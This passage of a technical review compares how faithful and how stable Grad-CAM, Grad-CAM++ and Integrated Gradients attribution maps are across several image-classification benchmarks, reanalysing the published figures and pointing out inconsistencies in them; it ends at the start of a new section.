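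Undoing the conversion (doubling and subtracting 1) gives raw rank correlations on ImageNet of about 0.93 for Grad-CAM and 0.21 for Integrated Gradients. The raw gap between the methods is therefore twice the gap in the column. A correlation of 0.21 means that most of the order of importance changes for Integrated Gradients, although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe the method as preserving the overall order while its top pixels change.

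Top-k overlap is low for both methods. An overlap of 0.060 corresponds to about 11 shared values among the top 100, and 0.314 to about 48. The top 100 are a tiny part of each map, which has 150,528 values, three per pixel. In an enlarged 7×7 map, the highest point lies at the centre of a grid cell, so it either stays put or moves by at least 32 pixels. Grad-CAM's strongest cell, or that cell's strongest neighbour, probably changes quite often even though the overall ranking hardly changes.

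### Problems with the FASS data

Three of the five changes provide almost no usable evidence because few pairs kept the same top class. After the sideways shift, only 0.1% of pairs did on average. On ImageNet, the shift, the brightening and the JPEG compression each left fewer than 0.1% of pairs with the same top class, or fewer than 40 pictures per network. These figures contradict the paper's statement that the smallest set of retained pairs contained 553.

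Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the shift changes so many predictions because it leaves a black strip at the edge. The strip covers 9% of the picture. But a 15-degree rotation leaves about 10% black, in the corners, and 36% to 68% of the ImageNet predictions were unchanged by it, depending on the network.

In other studies, networks usually keep their predicted class when an image is shifted. In *Lost in Translation* (2024), ResNet-50 did so for 91.6% of images under shifts of 9 pixels, and ConvNeXt-Tiny for 92.8%. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports 84% and 91% for two ordinary vision transformers under random shifts in which pixels pushed off one side reappear on the other. Increasing the shift from 9 to 20 pixels can hardly explain a fall from above 90% to 0.1%. A fault in the FASS software is more likely, in which case the few surviving pairs are not a representative sample.

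Another problem with the COCO pictures is that Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced each network's final layer with a new one for COCO's 80 classes but did no training on COCO, so the maps apparently explain an arbitrary score. On CIFAR-10, they kept the 1,000 ImageNet classes and enlarged the pictures from 32×32 pixels to 224×224. The most informative results are therefore those for rotation and noise on ImageNet, which they give in their supplement.

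| Network | Pairs kept, rotation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Pairs kept, noise | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.8% | 0.471 | 0.726 | 70.1% | 0.642 | 0.877 |
| DenseNet-121 | 58.4% | 0.466 | 0.761 | 70.5% | 0.642 | 0.915 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 68.3% | 0.483 | 0.779 | 71.3% | 0.613 | 0.897 |
| ViT-B/16 | 35.7% | 0.497 | 0.762 | 73.0% | 0.768 | 0.822 |

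These scores don't fit the published averages. All eight Grad-CAM scores are above 0.722, its published mean on ImageNet, so no weighting of them can produce that figure. The Integrated Gradients scores are likewise all above their published mean of 0.457. The paper's text also quotes Grad-CAM scores for individual models, from 0.790 for ResNet-50 to 0.829 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, which are also above 0.722. These model scores are unweighted averages over the five changes, so a handful of shifted pictures count as much as thousands of noisy ones.

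On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM's published mean is too high instead. It is 0.717, but the rotation and noise scores range from 0.449 to 0.645. The text also appears to swap two averages for Integrated Gradients on ViT-B/16. It gives 0.534 for ImageNet and 0.571 for CIFAR-10, but the supplement implies the reverse.

The averages are therefore unreliable, but within FASS, Grad-CAM has the higher score in all 24 comparisons across the three datasets, four networks and two usable changes. Its smallest lead is 0.028, for rotation on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50.

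### Rotated pictures and unrotated maps

FASS compares the map of a rotated picture with the original map without first rotating the new map back. A map that correctly follows the object therefore loses points, while a control map such as a centred round blob would get a perfect score because it never moves.

The penalty is also much heavier for detailed maps. A 15-degree rotation moves a pixel halfway between the centre and the edge of a 224-pixel picture by about 15 pixels, and one at the middle of an edge by 29. Both distances are less than the width of one cell of the 7×7 grid, so a broad Grad-CAM region still covers much of its old position. The fine dots of an Integrated Gradients map could move exactly with the object and still overlap with almost none of their old positions.

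Because of this, the rotation scores partly measure how coarse a map is. The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that geometric changes disturb maps more than changes in brightness or noise do (mean FASS scores of 0.497 and 0.557, respectively), because some of that difference comes from the object moving.

Noise leaves the object in place, which makes it the fairest of the five tests. Grad-CAM's lead under noise averages 0.21 on ImageNet, compared with 0.28 under rotation, but ranges from 0.054 on ViT-B/16 to 0.284 on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

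FASS applies fixed changes and doesn't search for the worst one. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) cites earlier findings that tiny changes, which an attacker can choose, may alter a map substantially.

### Why coarse maps are stable

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute Grad-CAM's stability to its 7×7 grid. They compare the grid to a low-pass filter, which removes fine variation and keeps broad patterns. The network's layers combine information from many pixels into each activation, so random errors in single pixels partly cancel. Grad-CAM then averages the gradients over all positions to get its weights, and adds up many weighted feature maps. Finally, interpolation keeps the ranks of neighbouring pixels close together.

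A simple model shows how much averaging can do. Suppose the value at each pixel is a regional signal with variance $S$ plus noise with variance $N$, and the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and between the two maps. If the signal is constant within blocks of $n$ pixels, and each block is replaced by its mean, the ordinary correlation between the maps is

$$\rho=\frac{S}{S+N/n}$$

With four times as much noise as signal, single pixels correlate at only 0.2. Averaging over blocks of 8×8 pixels raises the correlation to 0.94. These values are close to the FASS results for Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM on ImageNet, although Grad-CAM is not an averaged Integrated Gradients map and real noise is not fully independent. The model shows that two maps can correlate weakly at single pixels but strongly over regions. Averaging Integrated Gradients over the same 7×7 grid before scoring it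 would be a useful control, but FASS does not include one.

ViT-B/16 provides a weak test of this explanation. It divides the image into 14×14 patches, which gives it four times as many grid positions as the convolutional networks. Its Grad-CAM score under noise on ImageNet is the lowest, as expected if the explanation is right. But its score under rotation is about the same as theirs, and it differs from them in many other ways.

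In deep networks with ReLUs, gradients at single pixels are noisy. A pixel's gradient is a sum over a huge number of paths through the network, and a path contributes only while every ReLU on it is active. A slight change to the image switches some ReLUs on or off, so the gradient jumps.

Integrated Gradients dampens these jumps by averaging along its path, but it also accumulates noise where the output is saturated, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar note from earlier work. In the Inception experiment, the score of most pictures had levelled off by a fifth of normal brightness, so four fifths of the path lay in the saturated region. The attributions from that region must add up to almost zero over the whole picture, but individual pixels can still receive sizeable positive or negative amounts.

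Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so random noise in the pixel also affects the attribution directly. FASS uses a baseline of zero, which probably means the mean colour, since the networks take normalised pictures. If a pixel is 0.1 brighter than the baseline and the noise subtracts 0.15, the pixel becomes 0.05 darker than the baseline. Its attribution then changes sign even if its average gradient stays the same. Grad-CAM does not multiply by pixel values.

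Modifying Integrated Gradients can reduce the problem without switching to a coarse grid. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests one such modification on six networks. The middle half of the modified method's scores doesn't overlap with that of any competing method on max-sensitivity, the Lipschitz estimate or a measure of relative change. The size of the gain on the first two measures depends on whether the maps share a common scale.

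### Grad-CAM++ on skin lesions

The most direct comparison of Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients had the opposite result to FASS. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, audited a network that sorts pictures of skin lesions into four diagnoses. They applied six mild changes to the pictures: 15% increases in brightness and contrast, a gamma adjustment (which alters the mid-tones), slight blur, JPEG compression at quality 70, and shrinking to half size and enlarging again. None of these changes moves the lesion, so the maps need no realignment.

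Their stability score is the same 0–1 version of rank correlation FASS uses, averaged over the six changes. The table gives its mean and standard deviation over 16 pictures from each source, along with the raw correlation each mean implies.

| Pictures | Grad-CAM++ | Raw | Integrated Gradients | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 0.611 ± 0.380 | 0.22 | 0.891 ± 0.033 | 0.78 |
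| Smartphone photographs | 0.666 ± 0.240 | 0.33 | 0.821 ± 0.090 | 0.64 |
| Separate clinical photographs | 0.540 ± 0.387 | 0.08 | 0.876 ± 0.061 | 0.75 |

Integrated Gradients is more stable than Grad-CAM++ on all three sets, by roughly 2.4 to 3.4 standard errors if the two methods' scores are treated as independent. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the audit covers only 48 pictures and one trained copy of one network. Grad-CAM++ has a mean score of 0.540 on the clinical photographs, close to the 0.5 that two unrelated maps would score, so Shakir and colleagues overstate its stability when they describe both methods as highly stable.

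The Grad-CAM++ scores with a mean of 0.611 have a standard deviation of 0.380. If no picture had scored below 0.5, the standard deviation could have been at most about 0.21. Some pictures must therefore have scored lower, which means the order of their maps was partly reversed, with the strongest areas becoming the weakest. A change in the predicted class could cause this, but it would probably also have lowered the scores for Integrated Gradients, which hardly vary on the same pictures.

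The Grad-CAM++ formula is a more likely cause. The image part of this network is an EfficientNetV2, which normally uses the Swish activation function. Grad-CAM++ also did badly on the sign-language network, which uses Swish. With Swish, the denominator of the coefficient $1/(2+S_k g)$ can approach zero even where the gradient is positive. If $S_k g$ moves from −1.99 to −2.01, the coefficient jumps from 100 to −100, so a barely visible change to the image could flip the sign of a feature map that dominates the result. Nobody has tested this explanation on the skin-lesion network. Running plain Grad-CAM, which has no such denominator, would be a simple test.

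Integrated Gradients also does much better here than in FASS, where its converted rank correlation on ImageNet was 0.603. The changes here are milder, and brightness, contrast and gamma shift all pixels together. None of the six changes adds independent noise to each pixel, which the method handles worst.

A stable map did not guarantee a correct diagnosis. Shakir and colleagues show one correct and one wrong prediction from each of the three sets, with a stability score averaged over the two methods. The wrong prediction had the more stable maps in two sets. In one of them, a melanoma that the network mistook for a harmless mole scored 0.899, while a correctly identified carcinoma scored 0.677.

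### Grad-CAM++ on plant leaves

Grad-CAM++ can also be very stable. *AgroXAI* (Sathish Kumar and Balaji, 2026) applied it to a Swin Transformer that recognises plant species and disease from leaf photographs. Under brightness changes, noise, rotation and shifts, the mean rank correlation was 0.961, and the predicted class stayed the same in 97.5% of cases. This is a raw correlation, so the figures to compare it with from the skin-lesion audit are 0.08 to 0.33.

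In a second check, Sathish Kumar and Balaji used 42 pictures and a slightly different set of changes: brightness, weak noise, a shift of 4 pixels and a mirror image. They moved the maps back into their original position before comparing them, which FASS did not do. The mean correlation was 0.837 for Grad-CAM++, 0.701 for SHAP and 0.361 for LIME. The prediction stayed the same in all 168 cases.

When Sathish Kumar and Balaji replaced the trained final layer with random weights, the new Grad-CAM++ maps had an ordinary correlation of only 0.107 with the old ones. The maps' stability was therefore not just a result of being insensitive to the network.

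The changes were very small, though. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, a fifteenth of the level in FASS, and the shift was a fifth as large as in FASS, on wider images (384 pixels). The study did not include Integrated Gradients, which might also have scored well under such small changes.

### Stability of the method or of the network

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that stability depends mainly on the attribution method, so users gain more from choosing the right method than from changing the network. They compare an average gap of 0.21 between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients with a spread of 0.09 between networks, which they say is the largest for any one method. However, their supplement shows a larger spread on CIFAR-10, where Grad-CAM's average ranges from 0.555 with ResNet-50 to 0.719 with ConvNeXt-Tiny.

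In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that a stability result holds only for the combination of network and method that produced it. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's maps before and after fine-tuning, the stage of training that adjusts its deeper layers to the task. The comparison used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. Their main measure takes the region of each map that exceeds 0.2 of the map's maximum, then divides the area where the two regions overlap by the total area they cover.

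| Network | Overlap, Layer-CAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, Layer-CAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |

The stability ranking of the networks depends on both the method and the measure. InceptionV3 is the most stable network by overlap under Layer-CAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting base their case on this reversal. In their correlation results, however, ResNet50V2 scores highest under both methods, although it is the least stable network by overlap. DenseNet201 has a higher correlation than InceptionV3 under Layer-CAM and a lower one under Grad-CAM++, the reverse of their order by overlap.

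This experiment also changes the network instead of the X-ray, so even a faithful map may have to change. The experiment therefore cannot show how stable either method's maps are under small changes to the X-ray.

The FASS noise results are better evidence for Elangovan and Ting's position, because there the network is fixed. On ImageNet, ViT-B/16 is the most stable of the four networks under Integrated Gradients (0.768) but the least stable under Grad-CAM (0.822). With Integrated Gradients, moving from ConvNeXt-Tiny to ViT-B/16 raises the score by 0.155, and then switching to Grad-CAM raises it by only another 0.054. Under rotation, the method matters far more. The networks differ by at most 0.053 within either method, while Grad-CAM scores at least 0.255 higher than Integrated Gradients on every network, though the unrotated maps account for some of that lead.

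Grad-CAM's advantage is therefore well supported for strong pixel noise on ordinary convolutional networks, but it is much smaller on the one transformer in FASS, and Grad-CAM was less stable in another benchmark. The advantage doesn't necessarily extend to Grad-CAM++. Its maps have the same coarse grid, which can smooth out noise in the activations but can't correct a weight that changes sign, and they were less stable than Integrated Gradients on the skin-lesion network.

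## Studies that score both properties on the same maps

Three benchmarks score faithfulness and stability together. Combining scores from separate studies can't show a trade-off between the two, because the images, networks and settings differ. In the three benchmarks, Grad-CAM often leads on one property and Integrated Gradients on the other, but the property each leads on varies with the network, dataset and metric. Grad-CAM++ does worse than Grad-CAM on both properties in the larger of the two benchmarks that include it.

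### Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients on three networks

Kowsar and colleagues compared 11 methods, without Grad-CAM++, on ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base and CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. They drew 5,000 pictures from ImageNet and added ten medical datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images that they enlarged to 224×224 pixels. They scored only the pictures that the network had classified correctly. These are the ImageNet averages:

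| Network | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Infidelity | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.081 | 0.575 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 | 0.083 | 0.350 |
| ViT-Base | Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.138 | 0.095 | 0.400 |
| ViT-Base | Integrated Gradients | 0.404 | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.256 |
| CLIP | Grad-CAM | 0.384 | 0.248 | 0.137 | 0.299 |
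| CLIP | Integrated Gradients | 0.298 | 0.068 | 0.131 | 0.339 |

Grad-CAM has a better insertion score than Integrated Gradients on every network. Integrated Gradients has the better deletion score on ResNet-50 and CLIP, and the two methods are nearly equal on ViT-Base. Integrated Gradients is more stable on ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, but Grad-CAM is more stable on CLIP. The stability gap on CLIP is only 0.040, but with thousands of images it is too large to be due to chance.

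Adding Grad-CAM's leads over Integrated Gradients on insertion and deletion gives a rough measure of which method is more faithful overall. The sum favours Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 (0.200) and ViT-Base (0.126), and Integrated Gradients on CLIP (−0.094). On all three networks, the more faithful method by this measure is the less stable one, which is consistent with a trade-off between the two properties.

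The medical images don't keep to this pattern. Kowsar and colleagues report the following for ResNet-50 on OCTMNIST (scans of the retina) and OrganSMNIST (organs in CT scans):

| Dataset | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCTMNIST | Grad-CAM | 0.511 | 0.374 | 0.743 |
| OCTMNIST | Integrated Gradients | 0.612 | 0.146 | 0.307 |
| OrganSMNIST | Grad-CAM | 0.315 | 0.317 | 0.286 |
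| OrganSMNIST | Integrated Gradients | 0.365 | 0.162 | 0.618 |

Integrated Gradients is more faithful than Grad-CAM on both datasets by both scores. It is more than twice as stable as Grad-CAM on the retina scans but less than half as stable on the organ scans. The architecture and the two methods are the same for both datasets, so the methods alone don't determine whether there is a trade-off between faithfulness and stability.

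Ten medical datasets, each tested on ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, give 20 cases. In 11 of them, one of the two methods leads on faithfulness and the other on stability. In the other nine, Integrated Gradients leads on both. This split is close to what we would expect if faithfulness and stability were unrelated. Some of the leads are tiny, and two of the cases come from networks that put nearly every picture in the same class.

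### The claim of a trade-off

Kowsar and colleagues plot infidelity against max-sensitivity and conclude that the two "impose genuine trade-offs", because a method with low infidelity doesn't necessarily have low sensitivity. But that would also be true if the two were unrelated. If there were a trade-off, methods with lower infidelity would tend to have higher sensitivity. Elsewhere they call the two properties "decoupled", which fits their results better.

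The infidelity scores barely differ between methods. On ResNet-50 they range from 0.075 to 0.090, while the standard deviation across images is between 0.17 and 0.19 for every method. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients differ by 0.002. Max-sensitivity on the same network ranges from 0 to 0.773. The small spread in infidelity may be due more to rescaling the maps to a range of 0 to 1 before scoring than to the methods.

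The published ImageNet averages allow a direct test of whether there is a trade-off between faithfulness and stability. For each network, the next table gives the rank correlation between the stability of the 11 methods and each faithfulness score. A positive number means that more faithful methods also tend to be more stable, while a trade-off would give a negative number.

| Network | Infidelity | Deletion | Insertion |
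|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −0.51 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| ViT-Base | 0.35 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| CLIP | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

With 11 methods, a correlation must be above about 0.62 or below about -0.62 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Only one of the nine correlations meets this threshold, and it is positive. The threshold is also too lenient, because six of the 11 methods are Integrated Gradients or variants of it and so aren't independent. On ResNet-50, the infidelity results suggest a trade-off between faithfulness and stability, while the deletion results suggest the opposite, although both describe the same maps.

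Kowsar and colleagues also present their results as a challenge to Yeh and colleagues, who expect infidelity and sensitivity to fall together when a network is made more robust. But the benchmark compares different methods on ordinary networks, so it doesn't test this expectation. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks might behave differently.

Smoothing a single method and measuring both properties tests the theory more closely. The benchmark includes a version of Integrated Gradients that averages the map over noisy copies of the picture. On the three networks, this lowers max-sensitivity by 40% to 44% and raises the insertion score by 0.09 to 0.18, while deletion and infidelity get worse by at most 0.007. Smoothing therefore makes Integrated Gradients considerably more stable with almost no loss of faithfulness, much as in the experiments of Yeh and colleagues.

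SmoothGrad, which smooths plain gradients, raises the insertion score on ResNet-50 from 0.187 to 0.564 and lowers infidelity from 0.087 to 0.075, but it also raises max-sensitivity from 0.477 to 0.773. On ViT-Base and CLIP, max-sensitivity more than doubles. This may not be a real trade-off between faithfulness and stability, because averaging should make a gradient map steadier, as it did for Integrated Gradients. One possible cause is that SmoothGrad draws new random noise for each map, so its maps differ slightly even when the picture doesn't, and rescaling could enlarge the difference. That can't be the whole explanation, however, because the smoothed Integrated Gradients maps use random noise too.

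### How rescaling affects the stability scores

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM is much more stable than Integrated Gradients in FASS, but Integrated Gradients is more stable in this benchmark. The perturbations differ, but rescaling the maps to 0–1 probably also contributes to the discrepancy.

An Integrated Gradients map has positive and negative values, with most pixels close to zero and a few extreme ones. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 therefore squeezes most pixels into a narrow band in the middle. Suppose the attributions follow a bell curve and the extremes lie four standard deviations from the mean on either side. The rescaled values then have a standard deviation of 0.125, and two unrelated maps of this kind have a root-mean-square difference of about 0.18.

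If a Grad-CAM map has values spread evenly between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is 0.29, and two unrelated maps differ by about 0.41. Under these assumptions, reordering all the pixels in an Integrated Gradients map would change it less than half as much as reordering those in a Grad-CAM map. A rank correlation would detect the reordering.

For this reason, the lower max-sensitivity of Integrated Gradients is weak evidence that its maps keep ranking the same pixels highest. The same reason doesn't explain the reversal on CLIP, where the maps went through the same rescaling.

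### Errors in the published figures

Besides the four metrics in the ImageNet table, Kowsar and colleagues use two curves, which they compute by starting from a blurred picture and restoring the highest-ranked regions. The performance information curve (PIC) tracks the network's confidence relative to its confidence in the original picture, and the accuracy information curve (AIC) tracks whether the network classifies the restored picture correctly. Although these are different quantities, their ImageNet columns are identical to three decimals for every method, including the standard deviations, so at least one column must be wrong.

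The duplicate also affects the average ranks, which count all six metrics equally. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM ranks first on both PIC and AIC. With both columns included, its average rank is 4.50, against 5.67 for Integrated Gradients. With only one of the two, the average ranks are almost tied, at 5.2 for Grad-CAM and 5.4 for Integrated Gradients.

The main paper and the supplement give different average ranks for the same ImageNet comparison:

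| Network | Grad-CAM, paper | Grad-CAM, supplement | Integrated Gradients, paper | Integrated Gradients, supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.67 | 4.50 | 5.50 | 5.67 |
| ViT-Base | 2.17 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 5.17 |
| CLIP | 6.17 | 3.67 | 5.67 | 5.17 |

On CLIP, even the order of the two methods changes. Only the supplement's figures follow from the published scores. For example, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 ranks first on three metrics and third, tenth and eleventh on the others, which gives an average rank of 4.50.

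The result for occlusion, which here covers one 10×10 square at a time, is also suspicious. Its max-sensitivity on ResNet-50 is exactly zero for every picture. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to its deterministic sliding window, but determinism only guarantees the same map for the same picture, not for a slightly different one. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients are also deterministic, and occlusion scores 0.467 on ViT-Base with the same window.

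The smoothed version of Integrated Gradients also scores exactly zero on seven of the ten medical datasets with ViT-Base. Because it averages over random noise, its maps should vary at least a little. A bug in the sensitivity code would explain both cases and could also have affected other scores less visibly.

It is also unclear what the CLIP maps explain. CLIP normally classifies a picture by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes, but Kowsar and colleagues removed the text encoder and did not train the model further on ImageNet. Unless they had stored the encoded descriptions beforehand, the model had no class scores for the maps to explain. The reversal of the stability order on CLIP therefore needs confirmation.

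### Seventeen metrics in LATEC

An earlier benchmark, LATEC, includes all three methods and uses far more metrics. Klein, Lüth and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* to find out how much a comparison's result depends on the metric. It covers 17 methods and 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six stability and three the complexity of the map. It uses 2D images, 3D scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three networks for each, and tests 7,560 combinations in total.

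The 2D images come from ImageNet, RESISC45 (aerial photographs) and a set of retina scans. The networks are ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and the vision transformer DeiT. For each metric, Klein and colleagues take the median score over 50 images, average the medians over the nine pairs of dataset and network, and rank the methods from 1 (best) to 17.

| Metric | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Gradients |
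|---|---|---|---|
| **Faithfulness, mean rank** | 8.0 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Insertion | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| Deletion | 12 | 14 | 1 |
| Removal of whole segments (IROF) | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Infidelity | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| **Stability, mean rank** | 6.5 | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| Max-sensitivity | 12 | 15 | 1 |
| Continuity | 1 | 16 | 13 |
| Relative input stability | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Relative output stability | 6 | 10 | 12 |
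| Relative representation stability | 6 | 9 | 12 |

By mean rank, Integrated Gradients is half a place ahead of Grad-CAM on faithfulness, though Grad-CAM is ahead on six of the 11 faithfulness metrics. Grad-CAM has the better mean rank for stability. Ranks don't show how large the differences in score are. Klein and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as average in faithfulness and high in stability on 2D images.

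Grad-CAM++ does worse than Grad-CAM on nine of the 11 faithfulness metrics and all six stability metrics. This is the broadest comparison of the two methods, and it shows no trade-off between faithfulness and stability. Negative activations may partly explain the worse results for Grad-CAM++, as on the skin-lesion network, because they can occur in the layers used for the EfficientNet-B0 and DeiT maps. If they are the cause, Grad-CAM++ should do better when ResNet-50 is scored by itself.

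Integrated Gradients beats Grad-CAM on insertion here, unlike in most of the ImageNet studies. Two of the three datasets are retina scans and aerial photographs, where the evidence may not form one compact object, so highlighting a large connected patch would be less of an advantage. Removing whole segments favours the CAM methods, as expected, because their maps rank neighbouring pixels alike.

Integrated Gradients ranks very differently across the six stability metrics. It is first on max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate, which measure how much the map's values change, and between 11th and 13th on the other four. Three of those four are relative measures, which compare the percentage change in the map with the percentage change in the picture, the output or the network's internal activations. Pixels with attributions near zero can have huge percentage changes, and an Integrated Gradients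 map has many such pixels. The scale of its values may therefore partly explain both its first places and its low ranks.

Klein and colleagues measure disagreement between metrics by the standard deviation of a method's ranks. For stability, it is 3.3 for Grad-CAM, 2.7 for Grad-CAM++ and 5.2 for Integrated Gradients. Ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17 would have a standard deviation of about 4.9, so Integrated Gradients' ranks vary at least as much as random ones would, and their mean of 8.3 is a poor summary of them.

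They also test whether the ranks vary significantly less than random ones in each of the nine pairs of dataset and network. For faithfulness, they do in five pairs for each CAM method and three for Integrated Gradients. For stability, they do in four pairs for Grad-CAM, three for Grad-CAM++ and one for Integrated Gradients. With only six stability metrics, the test can easily miss real agreement, but a study that uses one or two of them could rank Integrated Gradients at either end.

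LATEC gives no general sign of a trade-off either. Across all 17 methods, the rank correlation between the mean faithfulness and mean stability ranks is 0.41, so the more faithful methods tend to be slightly more stable. Most of this correlation comes from LIME and Kernel SHAP, which do badly on both properties. Without them, the correlation is 0.15.

Expected Gradients, also called GradientSHAP, does well on both properties, with the best mean rank for stability (4.2) and the second best for faithfulness (5.9). It is a form of Integrated Gradients that draws its baselines from a sample of pictures and averages the results. Its ranking is consistent with Yeh and colleagues' result that the map with the lowest infidelity is a smoothed Integrated Gradients map with many baselines. Klein and colleagues also tried averaging over noisy copies of the picture in a separate experiment, but found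 no substantial improvement in faithfulness or stability.

On 3D medical scans, Integrated Gradients ranks ahead of both CAM methods on faithfulness and stability. Its mean ranks are 8.6 and 6.8, compared with 12.8 and 9.8 for Grad-CAM and 11.5 and 10.3 for Grad-CAM++. Three of the faithfulness metrics put all the methods in the same order, which is largely the order the paper lists them in, so these are probably ties. Leaving out these three metrics widens the lead of Integrated Gradients. Klein and colleagues attribute the poor CAM results to blocky maps, which come from enlarging a coarse grid in three dimensions.

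### Control maps in AI-image detection

LATEC ranks methods against each other, so one must come first even if none is good. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed baseline by using three control maps: random noise, a blob in the centre and the outlines of objects in the picture. All three are made without using the network, so if a method's map scores no better than these controls on a test, that test gives no evidence that the map reflects what the network does.

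The task was to tell AI-generated photographs from real ones in product reviews on an online marketplace. The detector consists of a large pretrained vision transformer, which Kuturin and colleagues left unchanged, and a small network that they trained on its output. In one run on 184 pictures, they measured infidelity for all three methods:

| Map | Infidelity |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 3.31 |
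| Grad-CAM | 2.14 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.22 |
| Control maps | about 1.1 to 1.2 |

Grad-CAM++ scores best of the three but only roughly matches the controls, while Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients score clearly worse. Without the controls, Grad-CAM++'s scores would look like a success.

All three methods were also extremely unstable. Kuturin and colleagues define max-sensitivity as 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after adding weak noise (standard deviation 0.03). The methods scored between 0.91 and 1.09, so the correlations were between 0.09 and −0.09, no better than for unrelated maps. The control maps scored 0.00, the best possible result.

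The FASS results for Grad-CAM were far better under noise five times as strong. The detector may explain the difference, because it has to pick up faint traces spread over the whole picture, and noise can destroy them. When Kuturin and colleagues saved pictures in eight different ways, their final detector's classification changed at least once for 33% of them. If noise changes what the network reacts to, a faithful map should change as well. The evidence is also thin, because the published settings limit the sensitivity test to ten pictures with two noisy copies each.

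### Why the controls can win on infidelity

A second test put the methods in nearly the opposite order. Kuturin and colleagues blurred the regions of each picture in order of attribution, averaged the drop in the detector's logit, and subtracted the drop for a random map. They used 200 real photographs with an AI-edited region and 60 fully generated ones. A positive number means the method did better than the random map, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

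| Map | Edited photographs | Generated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 [0.088, 0.158] | 0.069 [0.048, 0.092] |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 [−0.034, 0.053] | −0.042 [−0.077, −0.011] |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 [−0.027, 0.036] | −0.016 [−0.038, 0.007] |

Integrated Gradients clearly beats the random map on both the edited photographs and the generated pictures. Neither CAM method does, and Grad-CAM is significantly worse than random on the generated pictures. Grad-CAM failed to return a usable map for seven of the edited photographs and nine of the generated pictures. The maps for those seven photographs were completely blank, which happens when the weighted sum of the feature maps is negative everywhere and the final ReLU sets it all to zero.

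The way Kuturin and colleagues calculate infidelity may explain the contradiction. Attributions from different methods have different units, so the researchers multiply each map by the factor that best fits its predictions to the actual changes in the model's output. Because they blur a fifth of the picture in each trial, a map with equal values everywhere always predicts the same drop, and the best factor makes that prediction equal to the average drop.

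Suppose blurring a fifth of the picture lowers the logit by 1 in half of the trials and by 2 in the other half. An even map forecasts a drop of 1.5 every time and has an infidelity of 0.25. A second map has positive and negative values that sum to −1 over the blurred region when the drop is 1, and to +1 when the drop is 2. It identifies the more important regions perfectly, but the scaling factor that minimizes its infidelity is 0.5. This gives forecasts of −0.5 and 0.5 and an infidelity of 2.25, nine times that of the even map.

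A map can therefore score well on this kind of infidelity by matching the average drop, even if it doesn't distinguish one region from another. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ have no negative values, which makes the average easier to match, while the positive and negative values of Integrated Gradients can cancel. The removal test depends only on the order of the regions, so cancelling doesn't hurt the score there.

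The two tests may also have used different detectors. The removal results come from the final detector, but Kuturin and colleagues don't say which one produced the infidelity results. An earlier version of the detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and on that version none of the three methods beat the random map for either kind of picture. If a detector hardly reacts to a picture, there is little for any map to explain, so Kuturin and colleagues conclude that a ranking of methods is specific to the detector tested.

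Passing the control test doesn't prove that a map is faithful. Attention rollout multiplies a transformer's attention weights across layers to trace which parts of the picture feed into its output. It beat the random map by 0.159 on the edited photographs and 0.078 on the generated ones, more than Integrated Gradients did. In the study's JPEG compression test of stability, its maps had a rank correlation above 0.99 with the originals. Despite scoring well on both properties, attention rollout doesn't use the small network that makes the decision. Because the transformer was left unchanged during training, the method would produce the same map if the detector had been trained to recognise shoes instead.

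## How the choice of metric changes which method leads

The benchmarks compared so far use different networks, pictures and software, and any of these could change which method leads. Experiments can rule out these causes by keeping the maps fixed and varying only the test. When they do, the methods' ranking often depends on what fills the removed pixels, whether the test removes single pixels or whole regions, and how it measures the difference between two maps.

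### Agreement between metrics

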